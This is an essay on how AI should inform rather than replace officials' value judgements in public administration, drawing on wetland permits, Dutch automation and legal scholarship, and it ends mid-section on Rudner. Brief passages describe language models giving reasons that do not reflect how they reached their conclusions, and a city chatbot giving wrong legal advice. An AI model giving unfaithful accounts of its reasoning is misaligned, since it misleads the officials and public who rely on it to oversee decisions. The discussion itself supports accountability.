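# Advisory and decision-making roles for AI in public administration: keeping value judgements with human officials

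## Advice, decision and value judgement in public administration

Public administration is the part of government that applies law and policy to particular people, firms and places. Tax offices assess returns, benefit agencies pay or refuse claims, and regulators grant licences and permits. Each decision must be taken by an official whom the law, or a valid delegation under it, authorises to take it. Public bodies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to find facts for officials, predict outcomes, recommend decisions and draft the reasons for them. They commonly require that AI inform the official's judgement but not replace it. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether an agency has met this requirement, partly because a single decision involves different kinds of questions, some of which a computer can answer far better than others.

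### One permit, step by step

In the United States, a developer who wants to fill part of a wetland and build houses on it needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, a military engineering organisation that also regulates building and filling in the country's waters. A district engineer makes the decision, which centres on a "public interest review" set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *General policies for evaluating permit applications*. The work from application to outcome falls into six steps.

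| Step | Question in the permit case | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Gather facts | How much of the site is wetland, and what lives there? | A second survey |
| Predict effects | How much more flooding will there be downstream? | Later events, or a test of the forecast on past floods |
| Interpret the legal test | May the official count economic harm to a nearby town? | A court ruling |
| Weigh the interests | Are these homes worth the loss of this habitat? | No survey, forecast or ruling on its own |
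| Decide | Grant, refuse, or grant with conditions? | The act of someone with authority |
| Give reasons | Why did the habitat outweigh the homes? | Comparison with what the official actually considered |

A second person can check the answer to a factual question. Two surveyors who disagree about the edge of a wetland, for example, can go back and look again. The Tulsa District of the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers plans map-based software "to reduce subjectivity" in identifying land that falls outside the Clean Water Act, the federal water pollution statute. This aim is reasonable for this step, provided the software's makers have the legal definition right.

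A forecast can also be checked, though more slowly, and nobody can observe the same valley both with and without the houses. The forecaster must also choose how wide an area and how long a period to cover, and these choices are not predictions. They affect the answer for a single site because, as the Code of Federal Regulations warns, many small alterations can add up to a major loss of wetland.

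If the project would breach the Environmental Protection Agency's environmental guidelines for discharges into water, the district engineer must refuse it, whatever its benefits. If it complies, the district engineer weighs some twenty factors listed in the regulation, including conservation, economics, aesthetics, flood hazards, recreation, energy needs, property ownership and, last on the list, "the needs and welfare of the people". Courts can decide what belongs on such a list. In *Mall Properties v. Marsh*, a dispute over a shopping mall in Connecticut summarised by the Environmental Law Reporter (1988), the court held that the Corps may consider economic impacts only if they relate to changes in the physical environment. The ruling settled which interests the Corps may consider, but not how much weight to give them.

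The regulation deliberately leaves that question open. It requires the official to balance benefits against foreseeable detriments and adds that the weight of each factor will vary from one proposal to the next. Assigning those weights is a value judgement, a choice about what matters and how much, which facts and predictions alone cannot settle. Two district engineers could agree on every area measurement and flood forecast and still weigh the factors differently. When the official weighs public goods and harms, such as housing against habitat, this is called public-interest balancing.

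The law can favour one outcome without setting the weight of each factor. In general, the district engineer grants a permit unless it would be contrary to the public interest. For wetlands that the regulation counts as important, the engineer must first conclude that the benefits outweigh the damage. Two evenly balanced applications can therefore end differently, because whoever drafted the regulation had already made a value judgement about who should lose when the case is in doubt.

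*Buttrey v. United States*, a real case from the late 1970s, was much like this. The opinion published by Justia records objections that the housing project would destroy natural drainage, replace a wildlife nursery with homes, spoil an attractive wetland and raise the risk of flooding. Some of these objections are forecasts, and at least one is a matter of taste. In the finding reproduced in vLex's *Buttrey v. U.S*, the deciding officer, Colonel Ryan, weighed the total adverse effects against the benefit to the public and concluded that the public interest "would best be served by denial". The finding lists what Ryan weighed but does not specify how much housing would justify losing a nursery ground, and it is hard to see where Ryan could have found a standard for that.

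Deciding requires the authority to decide as well as the weighing of factors, so an adviser who has weighed every factor carefully has still not made a decision. The reasons given for a decision should report the weighing that took place, and a reviewer can compare them with the file. If someone who took no part in the weighing writes the reasons afterwards, the text may read just as well but not give the actual reasons for the decision.

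### Rules, standards and discretion

Discretion is the room the law leaves an official to choose among several lawful outcomes. Its extent depends largely on the form of the law. A rule ties a stated consequence to a stated condition, such as paying a benefit if the applicant's income is below X. A standard, such as "in the public interest", names an aim or a quality and leaves the official to work out what it requires in each case. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, make a similar distinction and conclude that law with an if/then structure translates easily into algorithms and decision trees, while law that only lists the interests an official must weigh is much less suited to this. The wetland regulation, like many others, combines a bar with a standard.

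A rule still contains a value judgement. Whoever set X weighed need against cost, and the clerk who applies X is applying that judgement. But the clerk can no longer respond to a case that the rule-makers did not foresee. In the Netherlands, a public prosecutor could once reduce a speeding fine if the driver showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing. A 1990 reform replaced individual assessment with fixed fines, and the law no longer allowed the reduction.

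Some discretion concerns facts rather than values. For example, Dutch officials who handled student grants sometimes had to estimate the income of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they had latitude in making that estimate.

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over benefits or sanctions, such as welfare workers, police officers and inspectors. Lipsky argued that their decisions, routines and ways of coping with pressure "effectively become the public policies they carry out". On this view, policy is what officials do in practice with the text a legislature supplies. This happens partly because resources are scarce, and no tax office can examine every return in full. It also happens because nobody can write instructions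 for every case an official will meet, a point that *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) takes from Lipsky and the organisation theorist Herbert Simon.

The early Dutch grants office left room for both personal attention and personal prejudice. Officials knew many of their students and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were getting on. They also awarded a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department turned down a student after seeing the student arrive by car.

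### Where the discretion went

Bovens and Zouridis traced three decades of automation at that office. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Each automated step required staff to standardise the step before it, and by the early 1980s officials only accepted or rejected the decision the computer proposed. A 1986 law set out the assessment in such detail that clerks only typed in forms and the computer made the decision. A person looked at the case only if the student objected. By the late 1990s students were entering their own data. Bovens and Zouridis call the successive stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy, with full, partial and no human involvement in individual cases, respectively.

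Their main point is that the discretion moved to the people who turned the statute into software. System designers and legal staff had to define vague terms, choose which data to use and decide how one process would feed another, and each choice applied to every applicant at once. In one instance they built into the student finance system a reading of the travel expenses scheme that an administrative court later rejected. Ministers and politicians had approved the budgets and amendments along the way, but there was never an explicit debate on whether the change was desirable.

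*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), an update of earlier research, reports that computers took 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that citizens submitted each year. Officials handled the remaining returns, which software selected using built-in fraud risk rules. In both agencies, the decision rules had become almost impossible to trace, even for the agencies' own technical experts. Data analysts, a newer group who look for patterns across whole populations, had gained wide discretion of their own.

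The thesis has limits, most of them acknowledged in the original work. It covers large "decision factories" working under detailed law, not schools, courts or social work. Ministers and senior managers keep formal authority over what the engineers propose. Other research reviewed by Zouridis and colleagues found that front-line staff in automated agencies still interpret and choose, though less visibly. The value judgements in an automated agency are therefore found in both its software and the decisions of its staff.

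### Support, automation and three kinds of system

A decision support system gives an official facts, scores, options, recommendations or drafts, and the official then decides. An automated decision takes effect without meaningful human involvement. Involvement is meaningful when the person is informed, has authority to change the outcome and acts before the outcome takes effect. The word "meaningful" is needed because officials can be involved only formally. In the early 1980s, Dutch grants officers formally assessed every application, but in practice, according to Bovens and Zouridis, they pressed a button to accept what the computer had produced. Their nominal decision support system had come close to automated decision-making.

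The underlying technology also matters. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five classes of system, which reduce to three for most administrative purposes.

Coded rules are instructions that people write in advance, such as those in Florida's ACCESS platform, which checks eligibility for public benefits. When such systems went wrong, it was usually because somebody had coded the law incorrectly. The wetland programme also uses software for questions of this type. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *USACE introduces new Regulatory Request System module* (2026) announces an online tool that lets applicants verify for themselves that an activity under a nationwide permit (a general permit for a class of work) needs no advance notification.

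Predictive scores come from a formula that a computer has fitted to past records. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in Pennsylvania, rates families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Auditors can read its formula, whereas the workings of a deep neural network are hard even for experts to inspect. Either way, a score is only a prediction. An agency still has to choose a threshold, the score above which it treats a case differently, because officials cannot tell from a family's score of 17 alone whether the risk is high enough to justify a visit.

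Language models are trained on very large bodies of text and produce new text on request. Since June 2025, New Zealand's Department of Conservation has used an assistant that lets staff ask questions in plain language about long statutory and policy documents and gives answers with citations. About 30 of a possible 80 to 100 staff use it repeatedly. They report faster searches, which is encouraging but does not show whether decisions improved. New York City's MyCity chatbot, meant to guide business owners through local regulation, wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Developers can also connect language models to other software so that they carry out sequences of actions, and Rystrøm and colleagues treat these "agentic" systems as a separate class. Distinguishing between types of system matters because, of the 91 much-cited papers on AI in government that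 they examined, 41% drew conclusions broader than the system under study could support.

A programmer cannot code "in the public interest" without first replacing the phrase with things a computer can count, and because this is difficult, many such standards were left to human officials. A language model can take the phrase as written and, if asked whether the wetland permit is in the public interest, will give a weighing, a conclusion and reasons in good administrative prose. Those reasons need not reflect what actually produced the conclusion, as Rystrøm and colleagues point out. The wording of the law used to help keep such value judgements with officials, but keeping them there now depends only on the principle that humans should make them.

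### The principle and its two claims

The New Zealand Ministry for Regulation's *Responsible AI in Action* (2026) sets out that principle fairly fully for leaders of bodies that license, inspect and enforce. It says that decisions affecting rights, obligations or public trust "must be made by authorised decision-makers, not automated ...". It considers human involvement most necessary at "points of consequence", such as licensing and enforcement, and AI most suitable for checking that applications are complete, validating data against known rules, flagging inconsistencies and triaging applications by risk. The ministry's companion sheet, *AI in Regulation*, assigns the fast work of scanning, sorting and summarising to AI and the slow work of weighing evidence and applying the law to people. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Responsible AI in Civil Works Planning* (2026) takes a similar position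 on water projects, as distinct from permits. It allows AI "as a decision support tool only" and bars planners from using it for the final selection of a plan.

Triage may not belong among the lower-risk tasks, because the Dutch tax example shows that whoever sorts the cases also determines which ones an official sees. The Ministry for Regulation warns more generally that decisions can gradually become automated without anyone consciously choosing it, and that having a human in the process is not enough by itself.

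Its guidance also conflates a claim about authority with a claim about ability. The first is that the law gives the decision to a particular person, and that accountability for it does not pass to the tool or the vendor. The second is that regulation depends on careful judgement, which is "something AI cannot provide".

The claim about authority needs support from statutes, delegations and an argument about who should hold public power. A system that outperformed every district engineer in the Corps would not weaken the claim, because the regulation would still name the district engineer. However, a legislature can change the law, as the Dutch legislature did for speeding fines.

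The claim about ability is empirical, and it may be true of some steps and false of others. The Ministry supports it by arguing that the systems recognise statistical patterns without understanding context, but does not compare officials and machines on the same cases. Some evidence from rule-bound work counts against the claim. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson (2000), who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where expert systems (programs of coded rules) fully supported them. Most errors arose where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily. Researchers can run such comparisons because a benefit calculation has a correct answer. To compare how officials and machines weigh homes against habitat, they would first have to define a better answer, and agreement with past officials or the courts would be at most a partial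 measure of it.

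## Why value judgements are reserved to officials, and the case against

Claims about what AI cannot do tend to go out of date, and some defenders of human judgement no longer rely on them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) accept as plausible that people can still catch errors of interpretation that machines miss, but they expect this argument to "wear thin as technology evolves". They and others have looked for reasons that would hold even if machines decided well. These reasons concern who has authority to choose, who owes the public an explanation, what it takes to treat someone as an individual, and whether people who judge others should be subject to the same judgement. Critics answer that officials often decide badly, and that insisting on a human decision can leave the public worse off.

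### The human record

A fair test compares an automated system with officials as they are. Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, begin from well-documented errors and biases in public administration, which arise in both individual and group decisions. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, gives the example of American federal sentencing. Until 2005, judges had to follow sentencing guidelines that worked like a very simple algorithm. The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker*. Differences between judges then rose sharply, and one study that Huq cites found that a defendant could receive six more months in prison by drawing a harsh judge. Some studies also found wider racial disparities. Huq also cites research in which probation officers who overrode risk scores made the predictions less accurate. However, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi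 (2026) review research on AI-assisted judging and find it so fragmented that it is hard to tell what is known.

Sentencing combines a prediction about reoffending with a value judgement about how much punishment an offence deserves, and studies of accuracy concern only the prediction. Huq acknowledges that differences between judges alone do not prove a fault, because deciding which differences are unwarranted requires a view of why the state punishes. A racial gap in sentences between otherwise similar defendants is much harder to defend, whichever view one takes. Consistency is worth having, but guidelines that gave a factor the wrong weight would repeat the mistake in every case.

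A preference for human decisions can also do harm when people apply it to questions of fact. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and returned to human choices, which found far fewer of them. Although deciding which neighbourhood should come first is partly a value judgement, whether a particular pipe is defective is a question of fact, and it is hard to see what residents gained from having people guess the answer.

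Solove and Matsumi (2024) reply that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and perhaps never will be. They also argue that automated decisions rely too heavily on what an agency can count, which changes the nature of the decision. On this view, a system may do better than an official only because it answers an easier question than the law requires. The argument about counting applies well to predictive scores but less well to language models, which can read an applicant's letter, so this part of the objection is already weaker.

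Accuracy strongly affects whether officials can claim to be more competent than machines, but it does not confer authority. A district engineer would have good reason to use a system that forecast better than the Corps could, and might owe an explanation for ignoring it. But the system would have no power to issue a permit, just as a retired engineer has none, even one with better judgement than the serving engineer.

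### Authority and the people who hold it

According to the argument from authorisation, a democratic legislature grants power over citizens on the understanding that somebody will answer for its use, so it gives that power to a named office. Ministers, legislators and courts can question whoever holds the office, and that person can be disciplined or removed. Nobody can hold software to account in this way, so a choice that a statute gives to an office should stay with the person who holds it.

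Schmitz and Bryson argue that discipline works on officials because officials mind losing rank, income or years of their lives. Legislators need this "responsiveness to penalty" to keep control of a bureaucracy. Software lacks it, so switching off a program may be prudent but does not penalise anyone. An agency that treats an AI system as the responsible party creates what they call an ethics sink, an arrangement in which responsibility dissipates. They blame ethics sinks on choices made by the institution and its technology suppliers, and do not think AI makes them inevitable. Their position allows extensive use of AI, provided that clear lines of accountability run to people and that staff can verify the systems they work with.

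Officials may have less of this authorisation than the argument assumes. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, observes that American agencies often settle questions that reasonable people disagree about, such as how far to cut emissions at the expense of production, without clear authority from Congress. Congress sometimes lacks the technical knowledge to answer these questions, and sometimes cannot pass a law at all. The Supreme Court has responded by moving power towards institutions the public can more easily identify. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, it overruled the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president.

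This argument is less persuasive when an official's mandate is doubtful, but the doubt is a reason to ask the legislature for a clearer instruction. It does not give an AI system a better claim to decide, even if models improve.

### Reasons and the people who write them

Dooling (2025), in *Ghostwriting the Government*, argues that a legal duty to give reasons requires an official to reason, not just to produce a document. Writing is part of reasoning. Judges sometimes find that their first view of a case "doesn't write", because writing it down exposes a problem they had missed. An official who signs a text they didn't write can skip this stage. Dooling concludes that officials who must give reasons breach that duty if they outsource the writing, whether to a lobbyist, a contractor or a machine.

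Dooling's *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand* extends the conclusion to editing, because a busy official may find it too tempting to accept the draft's framing. Dooling compared legislators, judges and regulators, and was surprised to find that regulators have the strongest legal duty to give written reasons. That duty comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how American federal agencies make rules and decide cases, and from related case law. The argument therefore applies most directly to regulations that an agency asks AI to draft.

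Dooling does not expect cabinet secretaries to draft their own rules, because a rule is the work of the agency as a whole. But if a secretary may sign what the staff wrote, the link between writing and thinking cannot by itself explain why the secretary may not sign what a model wrote. The best answer is probably that somebody inside the agency has worked through the reasons when staff write the rule, while perhaps nobody has when a model writes it. On this reading, the argument still rules out a model's draft that officials merely approve, but it does not obviously rule out having software look for gaps or improve the prose after an official has written out how they weighed the considerations.

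Huq doubts that the need for reasons can support a general right to a human decision, because governments often act without giving any. Police stop people in the street, and the Supreme Court declines to hear appeals, usually with no explanation. Huq adds that machine decisions do have reasons, which designers supplied when they chose the aims, the data and the features of each case that the system would consider. The first point does not affect Dooling's argument, which covers only officials who do owe reasons. The second point works well for a rule but badly for the wetland permit, where the regulation expects the weight of each factor to vary with the proposal. Designers cannot have had reasons for how to weigh the factors in a proposal they never saw.

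The reasons people give may not be very reliable either. Caputo cites psychological research showing that people often cannot report accurately what influenced their judgements. Language models have a similar fault. Caputo hopes that interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, will eventually let reviewers inspect a model's reasoning more directly than they can inspect a person's. If it does, the complaint that machine-written reasons are invented will weaken, but Dooling's argument will not, because even a faithful account of how a model reached its conclusion does not explain how the official reached theirs.

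### Treating a person as an individual

Many people feel that an official should judge their case without comparing it to other cases or generalising from them. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls this individual justice. Algorithmic systems generalise, so they cannot provide individual justice in this sense, however well they perform. Binns concludes that only human judgement can provide it.

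Individual justice differs from "individual fairness", which in machine learning research means that a system treats similar people similarly. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, finds that individual fairness contradicts individual justice. The contradiction arises because judging people to be similar requires comparing them. An agency that reports good results for individual fairness has therefore not shown that it considered anybody's case on its merits. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, draws a related contrast between predictive algorithms, which derive their authority from knowledge of whole populations, and the law's careful evaluation of one person.

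Huq tests this kind of argument against the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check. She made no progress until one conscientious person looked into the result and found that the system had flagged the wrong information. Huq thinks that letting everyone in Taylor's position appeal to a human being could make matters worse. People with money, education or confidence are more likely to appeal, whether or not they are right, and the reviewer cannot easily separate honest claimants from dishonest ones. Each mistaken reversal may take a benefit from someone who qualifies and give it to someone who does not. Huq would prefer to correct the data or the model, which helps everyone affected, including people who never complain.

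This reply is persuasive for Taylor, whose problem was an error of fact. Huq is also right that a new consideration is irrelevant when the law is a closed rule. A driver caught at 70 in a 50 zone gains nothing by showing that the road was empty. Under an open standard, however, a permit applicant or a neighbour may raise a relevant consideration that nobody thought to record, and adding a column to the database afterwards does not help with the next unforeseen consideration. Standards exist partly so that officials can respond to such considerations, although Huq suggests that an algorithm applying a standard to hundreds or thousands of cases may generate sub-rules that leave human review little to add.

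Binns accepts that individual justice can conflict with consistency, and that agencies may give some people an individual assessment by an official and others only a score. More capable models also affect the argument, because a language model can take in an unforeseen reason that an applicant explains in ordinary words, which the systems of a few years ago could not do. It is harder to say whether the model then judges the case on its merits or generalises from its training text, partly because officials learn from past cases too. Better performance will not settle that question, because the answer depends on what it means to judge a case on its merits.

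People may also want a human decision because they want somebody to hear them. Some researchers have found that people who get a fair hearing from an official tend to be more willing to obey the law afterwards, though others have challenged this finding. Huq suggests that dealing with a machine may sometimes be kinder, because people who seek welfare must otherwise reveal private failings to a powerful stranger who may simply dislike them. Huq also suspects that the wish for human contact will fade as people get used to machines. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a comment on Huq's article, foresees that the public may one day call for decisions by AI. Coglianese and Lehr (2017) support automation but still advise agencies to keep ways for officials to engage empathically with the public.

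### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson base their own defence of human judgement on equality. In a democracy, they argue, people who make decisions should themselves be susceptible to the effects of such decisions, so that judge and judged could in some meaningful sense exchange roles. They call this role-reversibility. On this view, a machine should not judge people, however good its verdicts, because it cannot itself stand trial, lose its home or go to prison. They add that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Their main example of role-reversibility is the criminal jury, whose members could one day be defendants.

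The role-reversibility argument does not depend on outcomes, so better technology cannot defeat it. But many human officials do not meet its requirement either. An immigration officer who is a citizen will never face deportation, and a district engineer may go through a whole career without wanting to build on a marsh. If decision-makers must be people who could realistically be subject to the same decision, much of ordinary administration fails the test. A looser version would require only that officials live under the same government and laws as everyone else. Most officials would pass, but passing would give less assurance that they can imagine themselves in the applicant's position. If the purpose of role-reversibility is to encourage restraint and sympathy, an agency might also find other ways to do that.

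In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody could automate it even in principle. Huq objects that mercy is discretionary, so nobody has a right to it, and it therefore cannot support a right to a human decision. This seems correct as an objection to an individual right, but a legislature could still choose to keep offices in which mercy is possible. It could also remove mercy without AI, as the Dutch legislature did with its fixed speeding fines.

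### A right to a better machine

Huq finds that none of the usual justifications supports a general right to a human decision. He proposes instead a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce and which would include protections for due process, privacy and equality. In the narrow statistical sense, a system is well calibrated if its predicted risks match actual outcomes. For example, about 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk of missing a court date do miss it. The right would entitle a person to a sound system, but not to a correct result every time. Criminal law similarly allows some wrongful convictions even though it requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Enforcement would focus on auditing the system's code and its behaviour across many cases.

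Huq, the best-known sceptic about a right to a human decision, poses only a limited challenge to the principle that AI should only inform an official's judgement. He confines machine decisions to high-volume matters with enough historical data to support predictions, and would exclude decisions that involve "ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments", which are roughly the choices at issue here.

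Huq, however, presents this limit as a technical one. In 2020 a machine-learning system needed a definite outcome to predict, such as a missed court date, and "the right balance between homes and habitat" was not one. A language model will answer the question anyway, so anyone who relied on the technical limit now needs a different reason for the exception. The most obvious candidate is authorisation. Huq's own remedy does not cover this case, because auditors can compare predicted floods with actual floods but have no record of correct weighings against which to check a model's judgement that the homes matter more.

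Value choices also arise within Huq's preferred domain. Mathematicians have shown that a risk tool generally cannot equalise all the common measures of error between groups at once, and Huq treats the choice among them as a question of equity that accuracy cannot settle. Summers (2025), in *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform*, proposes varying the amount of human involvement according to how far a decision calls for empathy, judgement or discretion. This suits mixed decisions better than a simple choice between human and machine, although somebody must still work out which parts of a decision call for those qualities.

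### AI as a means of scrutiny

Caputo is more hopeful than most about what AI could do for accountability. American agencies took on experts to deal with railways, then economic depression, then complex environmental science, and each time their work became harder for courts, Congress and the public to follow. To compensate, the law required hearings, records and written reasons. Caputo calls each such arrangement a settlement. Over time, these procedures also became hard to follow. A recent revision of the national limit for fine particle pollution changed one number, but it took three years and involved 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble.

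Caputo proposes a "fourth settlement" in which AI would make it easier to understand what an agency did. A legislator's assistant could ask in plain language which assumptions support a cost estimate, and see how the result changes if the agency puts a different value on a human life or gives more weight to future harm. Agencies would also keep a file on each AI system, covering its purpose, testing and changes, and courts would defer to agencies that had submitted their systems to proper audits. The proposal depends on audits becoming cheaper relative to the complexity of what they examine. Caputo accepts that otherwise the new file will only add paperwork. An agency could also design its explanatory software to favour the outcome it wants.

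Caputo does not extend this optimism to letting AI settle contested trade-offs. Caputo argues that these need democratic legitimation, which technical systems cannot supply "no matter how capable". An AI system that appears to resolve them risks "values laundering", or "obscuring normative choices behind a veneer of algorithmic neutrality". In the wetland programme, this might happen if the Corps combined flooding, habitat and housing into a single score, refused every application below a threshold and described the refusals as technical findings. Caputo would require agencies to record how they set any parameter that involves a value judgement. The danger predates AI, since scholars have criticised the use of scientific advisers in much the same terms.

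The weakest part of the scheme is its method for sorting decisions. Caputo treats permit approvals as an example of high-volume, low-discretion work, where AI can help most, and reserves the strongest warnings for prominent political questions. But the wetland permit is a routine approval that depends on an open-ended balancing of interests. An agency that sorted decisions by type or by public attention would misclassify it. Small value judgements like this probably far outnumber the prominent ones.

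### If a legislature authorised a machine

Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, consider whether Congress could delegate a decision entirely to a machine. American law lets Congress delegate rule-making power only if it supplies an "intelligible principle", and courts have accepted phrases as broad as "the public interest". Coglianese and Lehr reason that a machine-learning system must meet this test, because it needs an objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should maximise, which is more precise than the goals courts already accept. They add that courts distrust delegation to private parties because they have their own interests, whereas an algorithm is built to maximise whatever officials specify, and officials can change it or switch it off. They compare the algorithm to a thermometer that food inspectors use to decide how cold to keep fish.

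The objective function for wetland permits would have to specify how much habitat a home is worth. Whoever wrote it would be making the value judgement, so the argument shows at most that a machine may apply weights that authorised people have chosen. A case that Coglianese and Lehr cite fits this reading. In *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC* (2004), the Federal Communications Commission used audience figures from a private company, Arbitron, in its limits on radio ownership. The court found no improper delegation because the Commission remained "the sole arbiter" of whether a combination of stations served the public interest.

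The argument is harder to defend for language models. An agency could ask one whether a permit is in the public interest without anyone having specified how much habitat is worth. The model would still give habitat some weight, and its developer would have influenced that weight, perhaps unintentionally. The developer is usually a private company, which revives the concern about private interests that Coglianese and Lehr had set aside. The law has also changed since they wrote. Courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. An agency that reads "the Secretary" to include a machine would now have to persuade a judge that this is the better reading.

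A legislature could probably authorise a machine to weigh interests, in clear enough words, at least where no constitution forbids it. The argument from authorisation would then no longer apply, and a statute could also waive the duty to give reasons. But the applicant would still have no one to ask why the habitat mattered more. Legislators could repeal the scheme and the agency could replace the model, but both remedies would come after the refusal, and neither would involve anyone who had weighed that application. The weights might also change whenever the developer updated the model. Caputo would have agencies give notice of any update that materially changes outcomes, and would treat such a change as an amendment to the rule itself.

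Officials would also lose some of their independence from one another. Schmitz and Bryson, who draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, argue that a public service is stable partly because its members have different moral outlooks. They correct each other, question instructions and occasionally blow the whistle. Using one system for every application would remove much of this variety. But the variety also produces the unequal sentences that Huq criticises, and an agency that eliminated all of the inconsistency would lose some of the benefit.

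Requiring legislators to state the weights given to competing values could be a real gain, because the public could then read them and object. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, thinks responsible use of algorithms might serve democratic accountability better than present arrangements do. But legislatures often choose words like "the public interest" because they cannot agree on anything more exact. If a legislature authorised a machine and kept the vague wording, whoever built or configured the system would set the weights.

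## Finding the value judgements inside a technical system

A supplier can describe a scoring system's data, accuracy and error rates thoroughly without mentioning the value judgements its builders made. To find them, a reviewer can ask two questions about each setting: whether two competent people who agreed on all the facts could reasonably have chosen differently, and whether the difference would change who gains or loses. If both answers are yes, the setting contains a value judgement, which someone with authority over the programme should have made. If no such person made it, the agency risks what Caputo calls values laundering, even if nobody meant to hide anything.

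| Setting | Question to ask | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Which outcome does the system predict or rank by, and is it the one the law cares about? | The minister or board responsible for the programme |
| Proxy | Which recorded event stands in for that outcome, and whose past decisions does it reflect? | The head of the programme, after analysts explain the gap |
| Training labels | Who classified the past cases, and which way did they lean when unsure? | Experienced officials, who write a rule for borderline cases |
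| Threshold | How many wrongful actions would be a fair price for preventing one missed violation? | The legislature, minister or board |
| Weights between goals | How much of one goal would justify losing some of another? | The legislature, minister or board, or the deciding official where the law leaves the weighing to them |
| Cases left out | Who is missing from the data, or gets unreliable scores, and what happens to them? | The head of the programme |
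| Prompt (language models) | Which criteria does the prompt name, and what must the model fill in for itself? | Whoever has authority over the criteria, even if someone else types the prompt |

Analysts have to supply facts for every row, such as an estimate of how many families a threshold would affect. But their training does not equip them to say how many unnecessary visits are worth one child found in danger.

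### What the system predicts, and for whom

Homelessness policy often requires caseworkers to house the most vulnerable household first, while managers judge them by whether households stay housed. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) point out in *Budgeting Discretion* that the household in greatest need is not always the one that would benefit most. In their mathematical model, a household's gain from housing is unrelated to its need, so the neediest household gains most only half the time when two compete for a place, and one time in ten when ten do. Need and benefit are probably more closely related in practice, but the example shows why accurate prediction does not settle which of them to prioritise. An agency that knows each household's risk of becoming homeless again must still decide whether a high risk should move a household up the list or down it.

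Child protection agencies face a similar choice. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) summarises research showing that their tools concentrate on the risk of maltreatment and overlook families' strengths. An agency could instead try to predict which families would do well with some help.

Much child maltreatment happens unseen, so no agency has a full record of it to train a system on. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool therefore relies on a proxy, a recorded event that stands in for maltreatment. *AI Mismatches* (2025) explains that the tool estimates how likely a child is to enter foster care within two years. But officials and courts decide who enters foster care. If they have removed children from poor families more readily than equally endangered children from richer families, the tool will learn to treat poverty as a sign of danger. Its predictions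 will still look accurate, because analysts will check them against later removals.

The inputs need the same scrutiny. *The Promises and Perils* also reports that some tools use a family's cooperativeness with caseworkers to predict maltreatment. This may well improve the prediction, but it also means that a parent can get a higher risk score for arguing with an official, and no statistical test can settle whether that is acceptable.

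Training labels are the recorded answers from which a system learns. A case from toxicology shows how much can depend on them. In 1978 researchers at Dow Chemical published a study of rats exposed to dioxin, an industrial pollutant. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas 2000) recounts how pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver three times over the next twelve years and counted different numbers of tumours. The third count, which the paper industry requested, used a new classification intended to make things clearer, but the seven experts still disagreed and settled the matter by majority vote. Maine relaxed its regulation of dioxin after that count. Anyone who had trained a classifier on these slides would have built in the leanings of whichever panel supplied the labels.

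Some people are missing from the records, and the system predicts badly for others. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest in which research teams tried to predict how children's lives would turn out. It concludes that agencies should expect low average accuracy and large groups for whom the models consistently perform poorly. Somebody has to decide whether people in those groups get an official's full assessment, a cautious default or the unreliable score. Gaps in the records can also sustain themselves. If an inspectorate never visits low-scoring firms, it will not discover the violations there, and the low scores will continue to look right. Visiting a few of those firms at random would help, but it would leave fewer inspections for other firms.

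### How much evidence is enough

*The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), by the philosopher Richard Rudner, explains why even careful science involves value judgements. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, a manufacturer should want far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

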